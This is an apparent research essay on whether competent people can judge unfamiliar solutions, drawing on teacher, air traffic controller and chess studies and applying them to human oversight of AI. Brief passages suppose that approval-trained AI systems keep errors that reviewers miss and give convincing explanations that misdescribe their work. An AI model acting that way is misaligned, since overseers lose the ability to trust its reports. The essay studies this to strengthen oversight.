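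Qualified teachers can struggle to understand even a simple unfamiliar method. In *Teachers' Reflections on Nonstandard Students' Work*, Jakobsen and Ribeiro (2013) asked teachers in Norway and trainee teachers in Portugal about subtraction. The Norwegians had taken a translation of the Michigan test, which included a correct solution similar to the method usually taught in Portugal. The Portuguese trainees tried to explain the method usually taught in Norway. Each method is sound and routine for schoolchildren in one of the two countries.

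In the Norwegian discussions, one teacher admitted to skipping the question. A colleague had also found it difficult, despite having worked out many unusual methods before. A teacher at another school could only guess without asking the pupil, and would rather have asked than spend twenty minutes on the working. Asking is sensible if the pupil is in the room, but the interviewer pointed out that it isn't always possible with written homework.

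Jakobsen and Ribeiro give two typical explanations from the Portuguese trainees. One trainee wrote that it was impossible to know what the pupil had been thinking. Another reasoned that since the result was correct, the pupil must have followed the usual procedure and got confused when writing down the steps. The second trainee mistook a sound unfamiliar method for a badly recorded familiar one. An evaluator who makes this mistake will never ask whether the unfamiliar method works in general, because they don't realize the pupil used a different method.

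The study gives no failure rate. Teachers raised the question in only two of the seven Norwegian discussion groups, and the paper doesn't report how many trainees gave each kind of answer. But the problems were as simple as 51 − 17, so the difficulty can't have come from advanced mathematics.

Jakobsen and Ribeiro later worked with Maria Mellone on what they call interpretative knowledge, which lets a teacher make sense of pupils' answers that contain errors or that the teacher would not expect. The term describes a task more than a branch of mathematics, so it suits overseers better than the Michigan categories, which were built around everything a teacher does.

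### Why skill can make judging harder

Long practice may hide the knowledge an evaluator needs. Ball and colleagues describe the mathematics of competent adults as compressed. A beginner thinks about each step of a calculation, but with practice the steps merge into a routine that no longer requires thinking about the reasons. Most adults know that you add a zero to multiply by ten, but few ever have to explain why. The rule fails on 2.5, where adding a zero gives 2.50 instead of 25. People who use the rule avoid this mistake without noticing that they have switched to another one. A teacher has to recover the steps and the reasons behind them. Ruthven discusses a middle-school teacher who recognised mathematical connections so automatically that he had trouble following his pupils' thinking.

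Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger studied a wider version of this problem, known as the "expert blind spot". In *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning* (2000), they asked teachers and education researchers to rank problems by how difficult pupils would find them. Some problems were equations, such as 6x + 66 = 126. Others put the same kind of calculation into a story, such as finding the hourly wage of a waiter who works six hours, gets $66 in tips and takes home $126 in total. (The numbers here are invented.)

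Many teachers expected story problems to be harder than equations, but students found them easier. Koedinger (2012) presented results in which algebra students solved 70% of story problems, 61% of equations put into words without a story, and 42% of equations in symbols. High-school teachers, who usually teach the most algebra, were worse at predicting this order of difficulty than elementary and middle-school teachers. Nathan (2004) reports that 76% of 67 high-school teachers got the order wrong.

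A pupil can solve the waiter problem without an equation by taking 66 from 126 and dividing the remaining 60 by 6. Nathan and Koedinger found that pupils used different strategies from those most of the experts had predicted. Experts who use equations for such problems may forget that there is another way.

But expertise may not be the cause. The experts' predictions closely matched the order in which textbooks present the material, so they could have learned the wrong order from textbooks. Koedinger and Nathan (2004) report that teachers, especially those in high schools, tended to agree that pupils should master equations before attempting the same problems in words. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, Nathan and Petrosino (2003) found a similar belief among 48 trainees, and those who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to hold it, whatever their training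 programme or teaching plans. This fits the blind-spot explanation, but textbooks could also explain it, because people who study more mathematics spend more time with them.

Skilled teachers sometimes judge pupils' understanding accurately. Asquith, Stephens and colleagues interviewed 20 middle-school teachers for *Middle School Mathematics Teachers' Knowledge of Students' Understanding of Core Algebraic Concepts* and compared their predictions with pupils' answers. The teachers were largely right about how pupils understood variables, but less accurate about the equals sign.

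All of these studies tested predictions about pupils. A teacher who wrongly expects pupils to struggle with a story problem might still recognise good working when they see it. More direct evidence comes from mathematicians who took some of the Michigan tests. According to Education Week (2004), Ball said that they answered most questions correctly but often took much longer than experienced teachers. She gave no figures, and her own group had written the tests. Still, her account suggests that people with enough skill can usually unpack what they know if they have time, which an overseer with hundreds of solutions to judge may not have.

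### From pupils to AI systems

Knowledge of the subject itself should carry over best, because 35 × 25 splits into the same parts whoever does the multiplication. Binary search is a similar case in code. It finds a name in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range in which the name could be. Some versions include the last position in the range and others don't, so a programmer who memorised one version may think the other is wrong. But a reviewer can check either version if they understand that a name in the list must stay inside the range after every halving.

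Knowing many methods also helps, but an AI system may find one that nobody has catalogued. The evaluator then has to rely on the underlying reasons and work out from scratch when the method would fail.

Experience of typical errors carries over least well from teaching to overseeing AI. Children make many of the same mistakes year after year, so what a teacher learns from one class is useful with the next. Developers often replace an AI model within months, and the new model may make different errors. An overseer who has learned to look for the old model's errors can become confident and still miss the new ones. Without experience of the new model's errors, the overseer has to analyse each unfamiliar one, which probably takes longer, as it did for the mathematicians.

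Training on human approval makes this worse if, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, the errors that remain afterwards are the ones reviewers miss. The training adjusts an AI's way of working over thousands of rounds to produce whatever reviewers tend to accept. Pupils also want good marks, but they haven't been trained this way to satisfy a marker.

The same problem affects the Norwegian teachers' plan to ask the pupil. An AI system will readily explain its method, but if people's ratings reward convincing explanations, its explanation may be convincing but misdescribe what it did. The evaluator has to check the explanation against the work, or test the method on a case where the possible explanations predict different answers. For 900 − 25 = 875, asking for 32 × 28 would expose the flawed rule in either a pupil's or an AI system's method, but the evaluator has to know enough to choose those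 numbers.

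## Whether judging is a separate ability from solving

If judging a method takes knowledge that solving a problem doesn't, some excellent mathematicians should have trouble judging methods that children use. Researchers have studied whether the two abilities are separate by asking people to explain their verdicts and by looking for signs of more than one ability in the test scores of large groups of teachers.

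### Mathematicians and children's multiplication

In *Assessing Elemental and Structural Validity*, Hill, Dean and Goffney (2007) gave questions from the Michigan tests to 27 teachers, 18 mathematicians and 18 people in professions such as nursing and social work. Twenty-three questions were about mathematics and six were about common pupil mistakes. Everyone answered the questions alone, then spent about an hour telling an interviewer how they had reached each answer.

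Hill, Dean and Goffney describe related work by Laurie Sleep and others in which most of the mathematicians answered most of the mathematics questions correctly, but some struggled with a small number. When shown unusual ways of multiplying multi-digit numbers, some mathematicians could see that the pupil's answer was right but couldn't work out the pupil's method. A few called a sound method wrong because it wasn't the standard one.

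Any mathematician can multiply 35 by 25, so a lack of task competence can't explain these failures. They show that people who can do a task may still misjudge even a short, sound method of doing it. It is unclear how often this happens, because the paper doesn't give the number of failures, and one person in a group of 18 is nearly 6%. The paper also doesn't report how teachers scored on the same questions, so the teachers may have done no better.

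One person in the interviews was sure that a sound method of calculating with fractions or decimals was wrong. They recited the standard rule, saw that the pupil hadn't followed it, and concluded that the pupil had reached the right answer by luck. (The paper doesn't give this person's profession.)

Hill, Dean and Goffney acknowledge that the mathematicians' difficulties didn't quite fit their own definition of specialised content knowledge. The mathematicians seemed to lack flexibility with non-standard approaches, and they didn't notice that a step obvious to them might not be obvious to a beginner. The researchers suggest that flexibility and the ability to unpack familiar steps are both part of specialised knowledge, though people can need both outside teaching.

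Mathematicians did much worse on the questions about pupils' mistakes. One question was why a child might fail to solve 8 + 4 = __ + 5. Many children write 12 because they read the equals sign as an instruction to calculate. One teacher had seen this "over and over" in her classes. Teachers drew on their knowledge of pupils in about 40% of their explanations for this group of questions, compared with 2% for mathematicians, who mostly tried to reason their way to the answer.

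Knowing typical mistakes also helps an evaluator choose a good test. Hill, Ball and Schilling (2004), in *Developing Measures of Teachers’ Mathematics Knowledge for Teaching*, describe a teacher who wants to find out whether pupils can put decimals in order of size. The teacher can set one of three lists:

- 0.5, 7, 0.01, 11.4
- 0.60, 2.53, 3.14, 0.45
- 0.6, 4.25, 0.565, 2.5

A pupil who ignores the decimal point reads the numbers in the top list as 5, 7, 1 and 114, and those in the middle list as 60, 253, 314 and 45. The pupil still puts both lists in the right order. Only the bottom list exposes the mistake, because the pupil reads 0.565 as 565 and puts it last, although it is the smallest number.

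In interviews, many people who had never taught the topic, including mathematicians, saw no difference between the three lists, though they could surely have put the decimals in order themselves. They didn't know that some pupils ignore the decimal point, so they had no reason to prefer the only list that would have worked. The missing knowledge was small, since a mathematician who had heard of this mistake would probably have picked the right list at once.

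### How factor analysis looks for separate abilities

Interviews can show that some skilled people misjudge a method, but not whether judging and solving are separate abilities in general. Researchers investigate this with factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding groups of questions that the same people tend to get right.

Suppose a test has some questions that ask for an answer and others that ask whether someone else's method works. Scores on any two questions of the same kind have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. If scores on questions of different kinds also correlate at 0.5, a single underlying ability, or factor, explains the scores as well as two would. If they correlate at only 0.2, two factors explain the scores better.

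In the simplest case, every question reflects its factor with the same strength, λ. Two questions of the same kind then correlate at λ², and two questions of different kinds correlate at λ²r, where r is the correlation between the two factors. Dividing the second correlation by the first gives r. In the example, r is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which makes the factors easy to separate. If questions of different kinds correlated at 0.45, r would be 0.9, and the researchers would need a large sample to tell two factors from one.

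Hill, Ball and Schilling point out that the technique can make two abilities look like one if they happen to be correlated among the people tested. For example, if everyone in a sample learned to drive and to repair engines on the same course, those who did well at one might also do well at the other. A sample of drivers who had never repaired an engine would give a different result.

### One ability or several

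Hill, Ball and Schilling tested their questions on elementary teachers attending summer mathematics institutes in California, collecting 640, 535 and 377 sets of answers across three versions of the test. They set aside the algebra questions and compared models with different numbers of factors, using an index that is lower when a model fits closely and higher when it has extra factors. On one version, two factors had the lowest score, with 25,300 against 25,345 for a single factor. On the other two, three factors had the lowest score, with 22,477 against 22,506 and 16,152 against 16,219.

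These models mainly separated knowledge of mathematics from knowledge of pupils, which is not the same as separating solving from judging. The researchers therefore fitted another model, in which each question could depend on a general factor and one narrower factor. The general factor accounted for 67% to 77% of the variation that the model explained. But a narrower factor also helped explain answers to questions about analysing unusual methods, representing numbers and explaining common rules. It accounted for 6% to 29% of the explained variation in questions about numbers and arithmetic. Unexpectedly, choosing a story to fit 1¼ ÷ ½, which the researchers had classed as specialised, depended on the general factor.

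This result partly supports both views. Teachers who were good at ordinary mathematics tended to be good at analysing unusual methods, but something else also made a difference. Hill, Ball and Schilling concluded that teachers' mathematical knowledge has several dimensions, but Kleickmann and colleagues (2013), in *Teachers' Content Knowledge and Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, cite the same study as finding a single merged body of knowledge.

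Later American studies supported a single factor. Copur-Gencturk, Tolar and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of the Dimensionality of the Mathematical Knowledge for Teaching*, reanalysed test answers from 397 upper-elementary teachers and found that one factor was the simplest adequate explanation. When they fitted three factors, specialised content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge correlated at 0.96, making them practically indistinguishable. Common content knowledge correlated with each of them at 0.75. However, only five questions measured common content knowledge, all about the equals sign.

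Charalambous, Hill and colleagues designed a stricter test in *Mathematical content knowledge and knowledge for teaching* (2019). They took 13 questions that asked only for an answer, on topics such as exponents and prime factors, from a Massachusetts licensing exam. They compared these with 23 Michigan questions on the knowledge needed for teaching, including some about alternative methods of calculation. In one year, 247 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers answered half of the questions, and 214 answered the other half the next year.

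A one-factor model and a two-factor model fitted the answers about equally well, though neither fitted very well. Both scored 0.89 in the first year and 0.88 in the second on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 is the usual minimum. In the two-factor model, the factors correlated at 0.85 and 0.89. The researchers chose the one-factor model because it was simpler. They warned that their sample was small and that multiple-choice questions might miss knowledge that teachers use in the classroom.

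German researchers Krauss, Brunner and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Pedagogical Content Knowledge and Content Knowledge of Secondary Mathematics Teachers*, which tested 198 teachers. Some questions were purely mathematical, such as proving that 0.999… equals 1. Others asked teachers to solve a problem in several ways or to identify pupils' misconceptions. According to a review by Charalambous and colleagues, a two-factor model fitted best, with a correlation of 0.79 between the factors. The correlation was 0.96 among teachers in academic-track schools, who had received intensive training in mathematics, and 0.61 among the others.

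The same review covers an international study of about 13,000 trainee teachers in 15 countries. Models with two factors also fitted better than a model with one in this study. The correlation between the two kinds of knowledge was 0.85 overall and ranged from 0.65 in Georgia to 0.97 in Botswana. How distinct they appear therefore depends partly on where people trained.

It also depends on where researchers draw the line. The German tests count some of what the Michigan group calls specialised content knowledge as pedagogical content knowledge, and compare this broader category with pure mathematics. In *Teachers’ Mathematical Knowledge, Cognitive Activation in the Classroom, and Student Progress*, Baumert, Kunter and colleagues studied 181 teachers in Germany and found that pedagogical content knowledge predicted pupils' progress better than content knowledge did, with standardised effects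 of 0.42 and about 0.3. Pupils' progress depends on far more than how well a teacher judges their methods, so this is only indirect evidence about evaluators, but it does show that two abilities can correlate strongly and still have different effects.

### The objection to separating the categories

Howell, Lai and Suh (2025), in *Connected or compartmentalized knowledge use*, question whether researchers should expect test scores to separate the categories. They classified nine typical test questions about secondary teaching under five frameworks of teacher knowledge. Under every framework, all nine questions drew on more than one category.

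They compare the search for separate categories to early chemistry. Glucose and formaldehyde contain carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in the same proportions but behave very differently. The difference comes from how the atoms connect, so listing the elements can't explain it. Teaching similarly combines several kinds of knowledge in a single decision, a point Ruthven also makes.

Howell and colleagues think that treating the categories as separate has done some harm. The Michigan group dropped questions about pedagogical content knowledge from later versions of its test because they didn't form a clean factor, even though interviews suggested that the questions captured something distinctive about teaching. But Howell and colleagues don't want to abolish the categories, which can be useful even if people always use them together.

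If they are right, factor analysis is a poor way to decide between the two views of evaluators. Any question about an unusual way to multiply also requires ordinary multiplication, so people who are weak at arithmetic will tend to get it wrong. That pushes the scores towards a single factor even if judging the method takes extra knowledge.

### Why a single factor would not be enough

Even if a single factor explained both solving and judging, institutions that choose evaluators for their task competence would still need to know whether those people judge well enough. A correlation shows only whether the best solvers are also the best judges.

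Suppose everyone scores exactly 30 points lower on judging than on solving. The correlation between the two scores would be 1, and factor analysis would find a single factor. But a person who solves 90% of problems correctly would correctly judge only 60% of other people's methods.

Judging could also require a higher level of the same ability. Suppose a single, normally distributed ability determines both. Everyone above average (about 50% of people) can solve a certain kind of problem, but only people more than one standard deviation above average (about 16%) can judge an unfamiliar method for solving it. Then about 68% of the people who can solve the problem cannot judge the method, even though solving and judging depend on the same ability.

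Hill (2010), in *The Nature and Predictors of Elementary Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge for Teaching*, found something similar in real scores when she tested 625 elementary teachers from across the United States. The questions didn't form the factors she expected, so she combined them into a single score. Still, the questions on specialised knowledge were harder than those on common knowledge by 0.68 standard deviations. For illustration, if the chance of a correct answer follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1.2, an average teacher would answer about 63% of typical common questions correctly, but only 43% of typical specialised ones.

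The gap doesn't prove that judging methods is harder than solving problems. Questions about non-standard methods weren't noticeably harder than other questions. Questions that asked for the reasons behind a mathematical idea or procedure were harder by 0.65 standard deviations, but there were only ten of them, and a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Hill also designed the test so that the average teacher would get half the answers right, so the difficulty of each type of question partly reflects which questions her team chose to write.

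So far, the examples have assumed that solving and judging go together perfectly. When they don't, some people will be good at one and poor at the other. If both abilities follow bell curves and correlate at r, the share of above-average solvers who are below-average judges is:

1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. The table applies this formula to the correlations from the American and German studies. None of these studies measured solving and judging directly, so the shares only illustrate what correlations of this size would mean.

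| Group of teachers | Correlation between the two kinds of knowledge | Above average on one kind but below average on the other |
|---|---|---|
| German, non-academic schools | 0.61 | 29% |
| German, all schools | 0.79 | 21% |
| American, first year | 0.85 | 18% |
| American, second year | 0.89 | 15% |
| German, academic-track schools | 0.96 | 9% |

Even if solving and judging scores had a correlation of 0.85, almost one in five above-average solvers would be in the bottom half for judging. An institution that picked its evaluators by their solving scores alone would hire these people without knowing it.

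Even if solving and judging are separate abilities, being able to do a task could still be enough to judge an unfamiliar way of doing it. If almost everyone who can solve a problem can also judge other methods for solving it, institutions don't need to know whether solving and judging draw on one ability or two.

A more direct study would give people problems they have shown they can solve, show them sound and flawed solutions that use methods they have never learned, and count how often they accept a flawed solution or reject a sound one. The interviews with mathematicians and Jakobsen and Ribeiro's discussions with teachers about another country's subtraction method come close to this design, but neither includes these counts.

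### From teachers to overseers

When an organisation hires only people with high solving scores, the remaining differences in their solving ability predict judging ability less well. If the two abilities correlate at 0.85 in the whole population, they correlate at about 0.70 among the top half of solvers and about 0.55 among the top tenth. A harder coding test would therefore be less useful for finding the best code reviewers among excellent programmers than the overall correlation suggests.

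The results for German academic-track teachers are a reason not to rely on this arithmetic alone. These teachers had the strongest training in mathematics, and their two scores were more closely correlated than those of other teachers. Perhaps thorough training in a subject also improves the ability to analyse other people's methods. But these teachers also had classroom practice, and many overseers will have only the equivalent of the mathematical training.

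Practice doesn't seem to be enough either. Kleickmann and colleagues report that strong content knowledge doesn't necessarily lead to pedagogical content knowledge, and that an earlier study of secondary mathematics teachers found no correlation between years of teaching and scores on the pedagogical test. They cite research suggesting that teachers learn from experience when they also reflect on it, discuss it with colleagues or receive formal training. Someone who has approved AI-written code for years without finding out which approvals were mistakes may be in a similar position to a teacher who has experience but none of these.

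The size of the correlations varies with the people and the questions, so it is hard to apply to AI oversight. The interviews with mathematicians are more relevant. Some highly skilled people couldn't follow a sound method, even though the working was short, the arithmetic was elementary and the pupils weren't trying to mislead anyone. Experts seem unlikely to do better on longer and stranger work from an AI system unless they have help that the mathematicians lacked.

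## When competent people reject sound methods that are not their own

An evaluator who can see that a solution works may still reject it because they would have solved the problem differently. The clearest evidence comes from air traffic controllers, who must spot conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other) and change the course or speed of at least one aircraft in time. Most conflicts have several safe solutions. Engineers have built programs that suggest one, but several attempts to introduce such programs failed because controllers didn't accept them.

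A European research project called MUFASA studied whether air traffic controllers would accept automation more readily if it solved conflicts as they did. Its researchers introduced the term "strategic conformance" for how closely an automated system's way of solving a problem matches its user's. Earlier programs had imitated controllers as a group, which couldn't guarantee a match with any particular controller. The MUFASA researchers avoided this problem by not using a program to find the solutions.

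### Advice copied from the controllers themselves

The main experiment in *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) had 16 participants from the Shannon control centre in Ireland. Twelve were working controllers who handled aircraft between airports, three were finishing their training for that job, and one worked in an airport tower. They had 2.5 years of experience on average.

In the first week, the participants solved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations, each with one planned conflict among other traffic. All the aircraft flew at the same height, so participants could change only their direction and speed. One person might turn aircraft B right, while another might slow aircraft A. There were only four different conflicts, but the researchers rotated each one and renamed the entry and exit points, so participants solved each conflict four times without noticing the repetition.

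The researchers spent two weeks turning the recordings into advice. The same people then came back to work with what they believed was an automated assistant. Each time a suggested manoeuvre appeared on the screen, they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the suggestions were the participant's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved it safely in a different way.

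| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average agreement, in standard deviations from the mean | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant, and participants said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own solutions. (The totals amount to 32 suggestions per person, twice the 16 that Westin's description of the final week would give.)

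The most surprising result is that participants rejected 64 of their own solutions, or 25%. They rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions. If whatever made them reject their own solutions also affected how they judged their colleagues', the difference in method accounts for only about 18 of those 43 percentage points.

Workload affected acceptance about as much as whose solution it was. Participants accepted 75% of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57% in light traffic. Westin suggests that people under time pressure may not have evaluated the advice fully. A high acceptance rate may therefore mean that evaluators agreed with a method or that they lacked time to think it through.

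### What a rejection shows

Every suggestion solved the conflict, so every rejection turned down a sound solution, but the participants didn't necessarily misjudge it. The researchers had told them that the advice would always work, though it might not be the best solution, and had encouraged them to find one they preferred. The display also marked which directions were safe, so a participant could know that a suggestion was safe and still choose something else. Preferring your own solution isn't a mistake when both work. It may be sensible, because a controller who picks a manoeuvre has to keep track of its consequences.

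Overseers' preference for their own methods does more harm when their verdicts train an AI system, because the system would learn to imitate them. It would help to ask overseers separately whether a solution is sound and whether they would have chosen it.

A preference for one's own methods can't explain why people reject their own solutions. Westin considers two other explanations, that controllers are inconsistent and that they distrust advice, perhaps especially from a machine.

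Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) studied consistency in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* by giving five experienced controllers and nine trainees in Sweden the same disguised conflict four times. Two aircraft were approaching the same point at right angles, and the researchers recorded whether participants steered the first aircraft they chose behind or in front of the other. Eleven of the 14 participants made the same choice at least three times, with seven steering behind and four in front.

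That test of consistency is easy to pass by chance. Four coin flips land on the same side at least three times with a probability of 10/16, so about nine people in 14 would pass by choosing at random. Making the same choice all four times is better evidence, and six people did so, when chance would produce fewer than two. Some controllers therefore do have a stable general approach.

The controllers were much less consistent about the details. Only three of the 14 usually chose the same aircraft, the same kind of change and the same direction, and only one of those three did so every time. Eight people picked each aircraft twice. A replay copies all of these details, including any the controller may have chosen almost at random. It could easily suggest a controller's own earlier left turn on a day when they would have turned right.

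Some of the replays may also have been inexact. Westin, Borst and Hilburn write in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that the "own" solutions in the Irish experiment were a mixture of exact copies and averages of what the person had done across the repetitions. A person might never choose the average of their own solutions. This weakens the claim that people rejected their own work a quarter of the time, but it doesn't affect the finding that they accepted advice more often when it resembled what they had done.

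The evidence on distrust is thinner. In the same follow-up, researchers gave five experienced controllers advice and attributed it sometimes to a human controller and sometimes to automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so the experiment couldn't show whether the source affected acceptance. Two of them admitted in a questionnaire that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Participants also rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. People may distrust a machine slightly more without acting on it, but five controllers are too few to settle this.

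Nine trainees in another part of the study accepted 78% of suggestions based on their own style and 67% of those based on a colleague's. The difference is in the same direction as in Ireland, but with 18 suggestions of each kind, it is only two suggestions.

### Personalised, average and optimised advice

A later project, MAHALO, used machine learning to generate the advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports trials with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analyses the results of 32 of them (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden). A companion paper, *Learning for Air Traffic Management* by Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), reports 35 participants in one place and 36 in another. The Italian controllers averaged 21 years of experience and the Swedish controllers 16.5, far more than the participants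 from Shannon.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and suggested a change of direction for each conflict. The suggestions came in three kinds:

- Personalised suggestions followed patterns in the controller's own solutions.
- Group suggestions came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised suggestions came from a model that ignored what controllers had done and tried to keep the aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

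The researchers also varied the explanation. The simplest version showed controllers only a line marking the new direction. The next added a diagram of the safe and unsafe directions, and the fullest also added a short text that included how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller saw all nine combinations for two different conflicts. They could accept or alter a suggestion, and in Sweden they could also reject it.

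If controllers simply liked their own methods best, they should have agreed most with the personalised suggestions everywhere. They didn't.

| Trial | Suggestions that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimised |
| Italy, conflict B | Depended on the explanation |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personalised and optimised, both ahead of group |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personalised and group, both ahead of optimised |

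On the first Italian conflict, controllers who saw only the line even rated the personalised suggestions as less like their own solutions than the optimised ones. The personalised models evidently did not capture individual controllers' methods well. The researchers had too little data to train a separate model for each controller, so they built the models from patterns in six solutions to the same conflict. Most controllers' methods were also hard to imitate because they had varied which aircraft they turned, which way and how far.

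The optimised suggestions also differed between the countries. Controllers normally have to keep aircraft at the same height at least 5 nautical miles apart. In Italy, the suggestions came early and aimed for a gap of about 7 miles, while in Sweden they came late and aimed for more than 10. The researchers found that controllers tended to respond better when the suggested gap was close to the one they usually left. On the second Italian conflict, with the fullest explanation, half of the controllers whose usual gap was closest to the suggested one did not change it. The typical change in the other group was 2.6 miles. However, these comparisons involved groups of only seven or nine people. Many showed no significant difference, and one showed the opposite pattern.

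Better explanations didn't make controllers more willing to accept advice overall, and if anything the results suggested that they became less willing. Westin and colleagues think that information about the gap helped controllers notice that they would have chosen a different one. The explanation covered what the system was aiming for, but not why that might be better than their own plan. An evaluator judging whether an unfamiliar method is sound would need the second kind of explanation.

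Cocchioni and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that a system doesn't need to be transparent as long as it is "doing the right thing". But in these trials, "right" largely meant close to what the controller preferred. In their guidelines, they also see no added benefit in group-based advice, although Swedish controllers preferred it to optimised advice on one of the two conflicts.

The earlier follow-up proposed introducing new automation in the user's own style, then moving it gradually towards better solutions as trust grows. This might stop people from rejecting a good system before they are familiar with it. But learning to trust a system while it copies them doesn't show that people can judge it once it does something new. Westin warns that matching a person's style can increase their trust regardless of how well the system performs.

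It is also uncertain how far this applies to AI systems that write code or proofs. A controller judges a single manoeuvre in a few seconds, using a screen that helps show whether it is safe. A long program has many more places where the overseer would have done something differently, and no display shows which differences are harmless.

### When a familiar solution hides a better one

The controllers could at least see the alternative. A familiar solution can stop people from noticing another one, which is called the Einstellung effect (from the German word for a mental set). In the classic experiments, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jugs. Suppose the jugs hold 23, 49 and 3 litres and you need 20. You can fill the 49-litre jug and pour off 23, then 3, then 3 again, or you can fill the 23-litre jug and pour off 3. After several problems that required the long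 method, more than 80% of people missed the short one.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, tested whether this also happens to experts. They showed strong chess players a position that White could win in two ways. One was a well-known five-move checkmate sequence called a smothered mate. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had unlimited time and knew to look for the shortest win.

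All of the grandmasters found the shorter win. Half of the international masters did, along with 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters, the weakest group. The players who missed it then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that the familiar win no longer worked. All of them now found the three-move win, so they had known enough to find it the first time, but the familiar solution had kept them from seeing it. The researchers compared them with weaker players who saw only the second position, and estimated that the familiar solution had reduced their performance to that of players three standard deviations less skilled.

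All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter, most for no more than about ten seconds. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recorded where expert players looked during this kind of search in *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008). The players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the parts of the board that mattered for the one they already had. However, Sheridan and Reingold found that all of the experts avoided the familiar move when it was a serious mistake (*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, 2013).

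These experiments measured whether people could find a better solution, while an evaluator normally receives one. Bilalić and colleagues showed both wins to another 12 experts and asked how many players would find the shorter one. The experts guessed 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters, but the real figures were 18% and 0%. One expert said that no master would miss it. The shorter win apparently looked obvious once pointed out, which supports the view that judging a solution is easier than finding it.

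But a player can easily check a three-move checkmate by going through Black's possible replies. When a method is harder to check, the evaluator has to find some things unaided, such as the reason for an odd step or a case where the method would fail. The first explanation that comes to mind may then keep them from finding a better one. This may have happened to the trainee teacher in Portugal who mistook another country's subtraction method for a muddled version of the usual one.

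The grandmaster results are encouraging for people who select evaluators by task competence, because the most skilled players were the least likely to get stuck. But the masters who missed the shorter win were still far better than the average player, and an organisation would normally consider them well qualified.

### Rejecting your own argument

Being critical of other people's solutions can also make an evaluator more accurate. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, asked people to solve reasoning problems and give an argument for each answer. They then judged other people's arguments about the same problems, but one of these was their own argument, which the researchers had attributed to someone else.

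Business Insider reports that 56% of the participants who didn't notice rejected their own argument in one experiment, and 58% did in another. Both rates are more than twice the rate at which the controllers rejected their own solutions.

Many of these rejections were improvements. In the experiment with the 56% rejection rate, 41% of the participants who missed the trick had originally given the correct answer, and 62% identified it when they judged the argument as someone else's. This means at least 21 of every 100 must have rejected a wrong argument of their own. The participants were more likely to reject their own arguments when the answer was invalid, so they hadn't just become stricter. Trouche and colleagues concluded that people distinguish good arguments from bad ones better when they think someone else wrote them.

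This result calls for caution. According to Discover's article *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, about half of the participants noticed the trick, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Those people tended to have done well on the logic problems. The remaining participants may simply have paid little attention the first time.

The two experiments are consistent because the evaluators were judging different kinds of things. A logic problem has a right answer, so checking it again critically can correct a mistake. The controllers were choosing between manoeuvres that all worked, so being critical could only give them reasons to prefer one over another. Much of what overseers judge involves both possible mistakes and choices between methods that work. A reviewer who distrusts an AI system's code may catch a real bug and also ask for a change that makes no difference.

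### Scores for unfamiliar research

Scientists who review research proposals have an even harder job, because nobody yet knows whether the proposed method will work. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment at a leading research university, randomly assigning proposals to reviewers and collecting 2,130 scores. Random assignment matters because reviewers normally see proposals from their own field, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a reviewer's background from the quality of the work.

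Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, as we would expect if experts distrust unfamiliar methods. But they also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, so expertise doesn't simply make reviewers favour what they know. People who know an area well may notice more problems with work in it.

The experiment can't show how many of the low scores were wrong. In some fields, novel research fails more often than conventional research, and a reviewer who marks it down may be allowing for that risk. To count wrongful rejections, someone would have to fund the rejected proposals too and see whether they succeeded.

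### Move 37

In a well-known case from Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones, experts did find out how an AI's strange choice turned out. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had long considered this kind of move too high so early in the game, because it lets the opponent build secure territory underneath.

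Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, called AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol very strange. His fellow commentator, Chris Garlock, thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten a few months earlier, was also puzzled at first but came to see it as beautiful. DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

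Winning a game doesn't prove that any particular move was good, since a strong player can recover from a bad one. The experts changed their minds because they saw how the stone worked with others later in the game and came to respect the program more. They had time for this because AlphaGo didn't need their approval to play. A professional assigned to block the program's obvious mistakes might have blocked move 37.

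## When competent people accept flawed solutions

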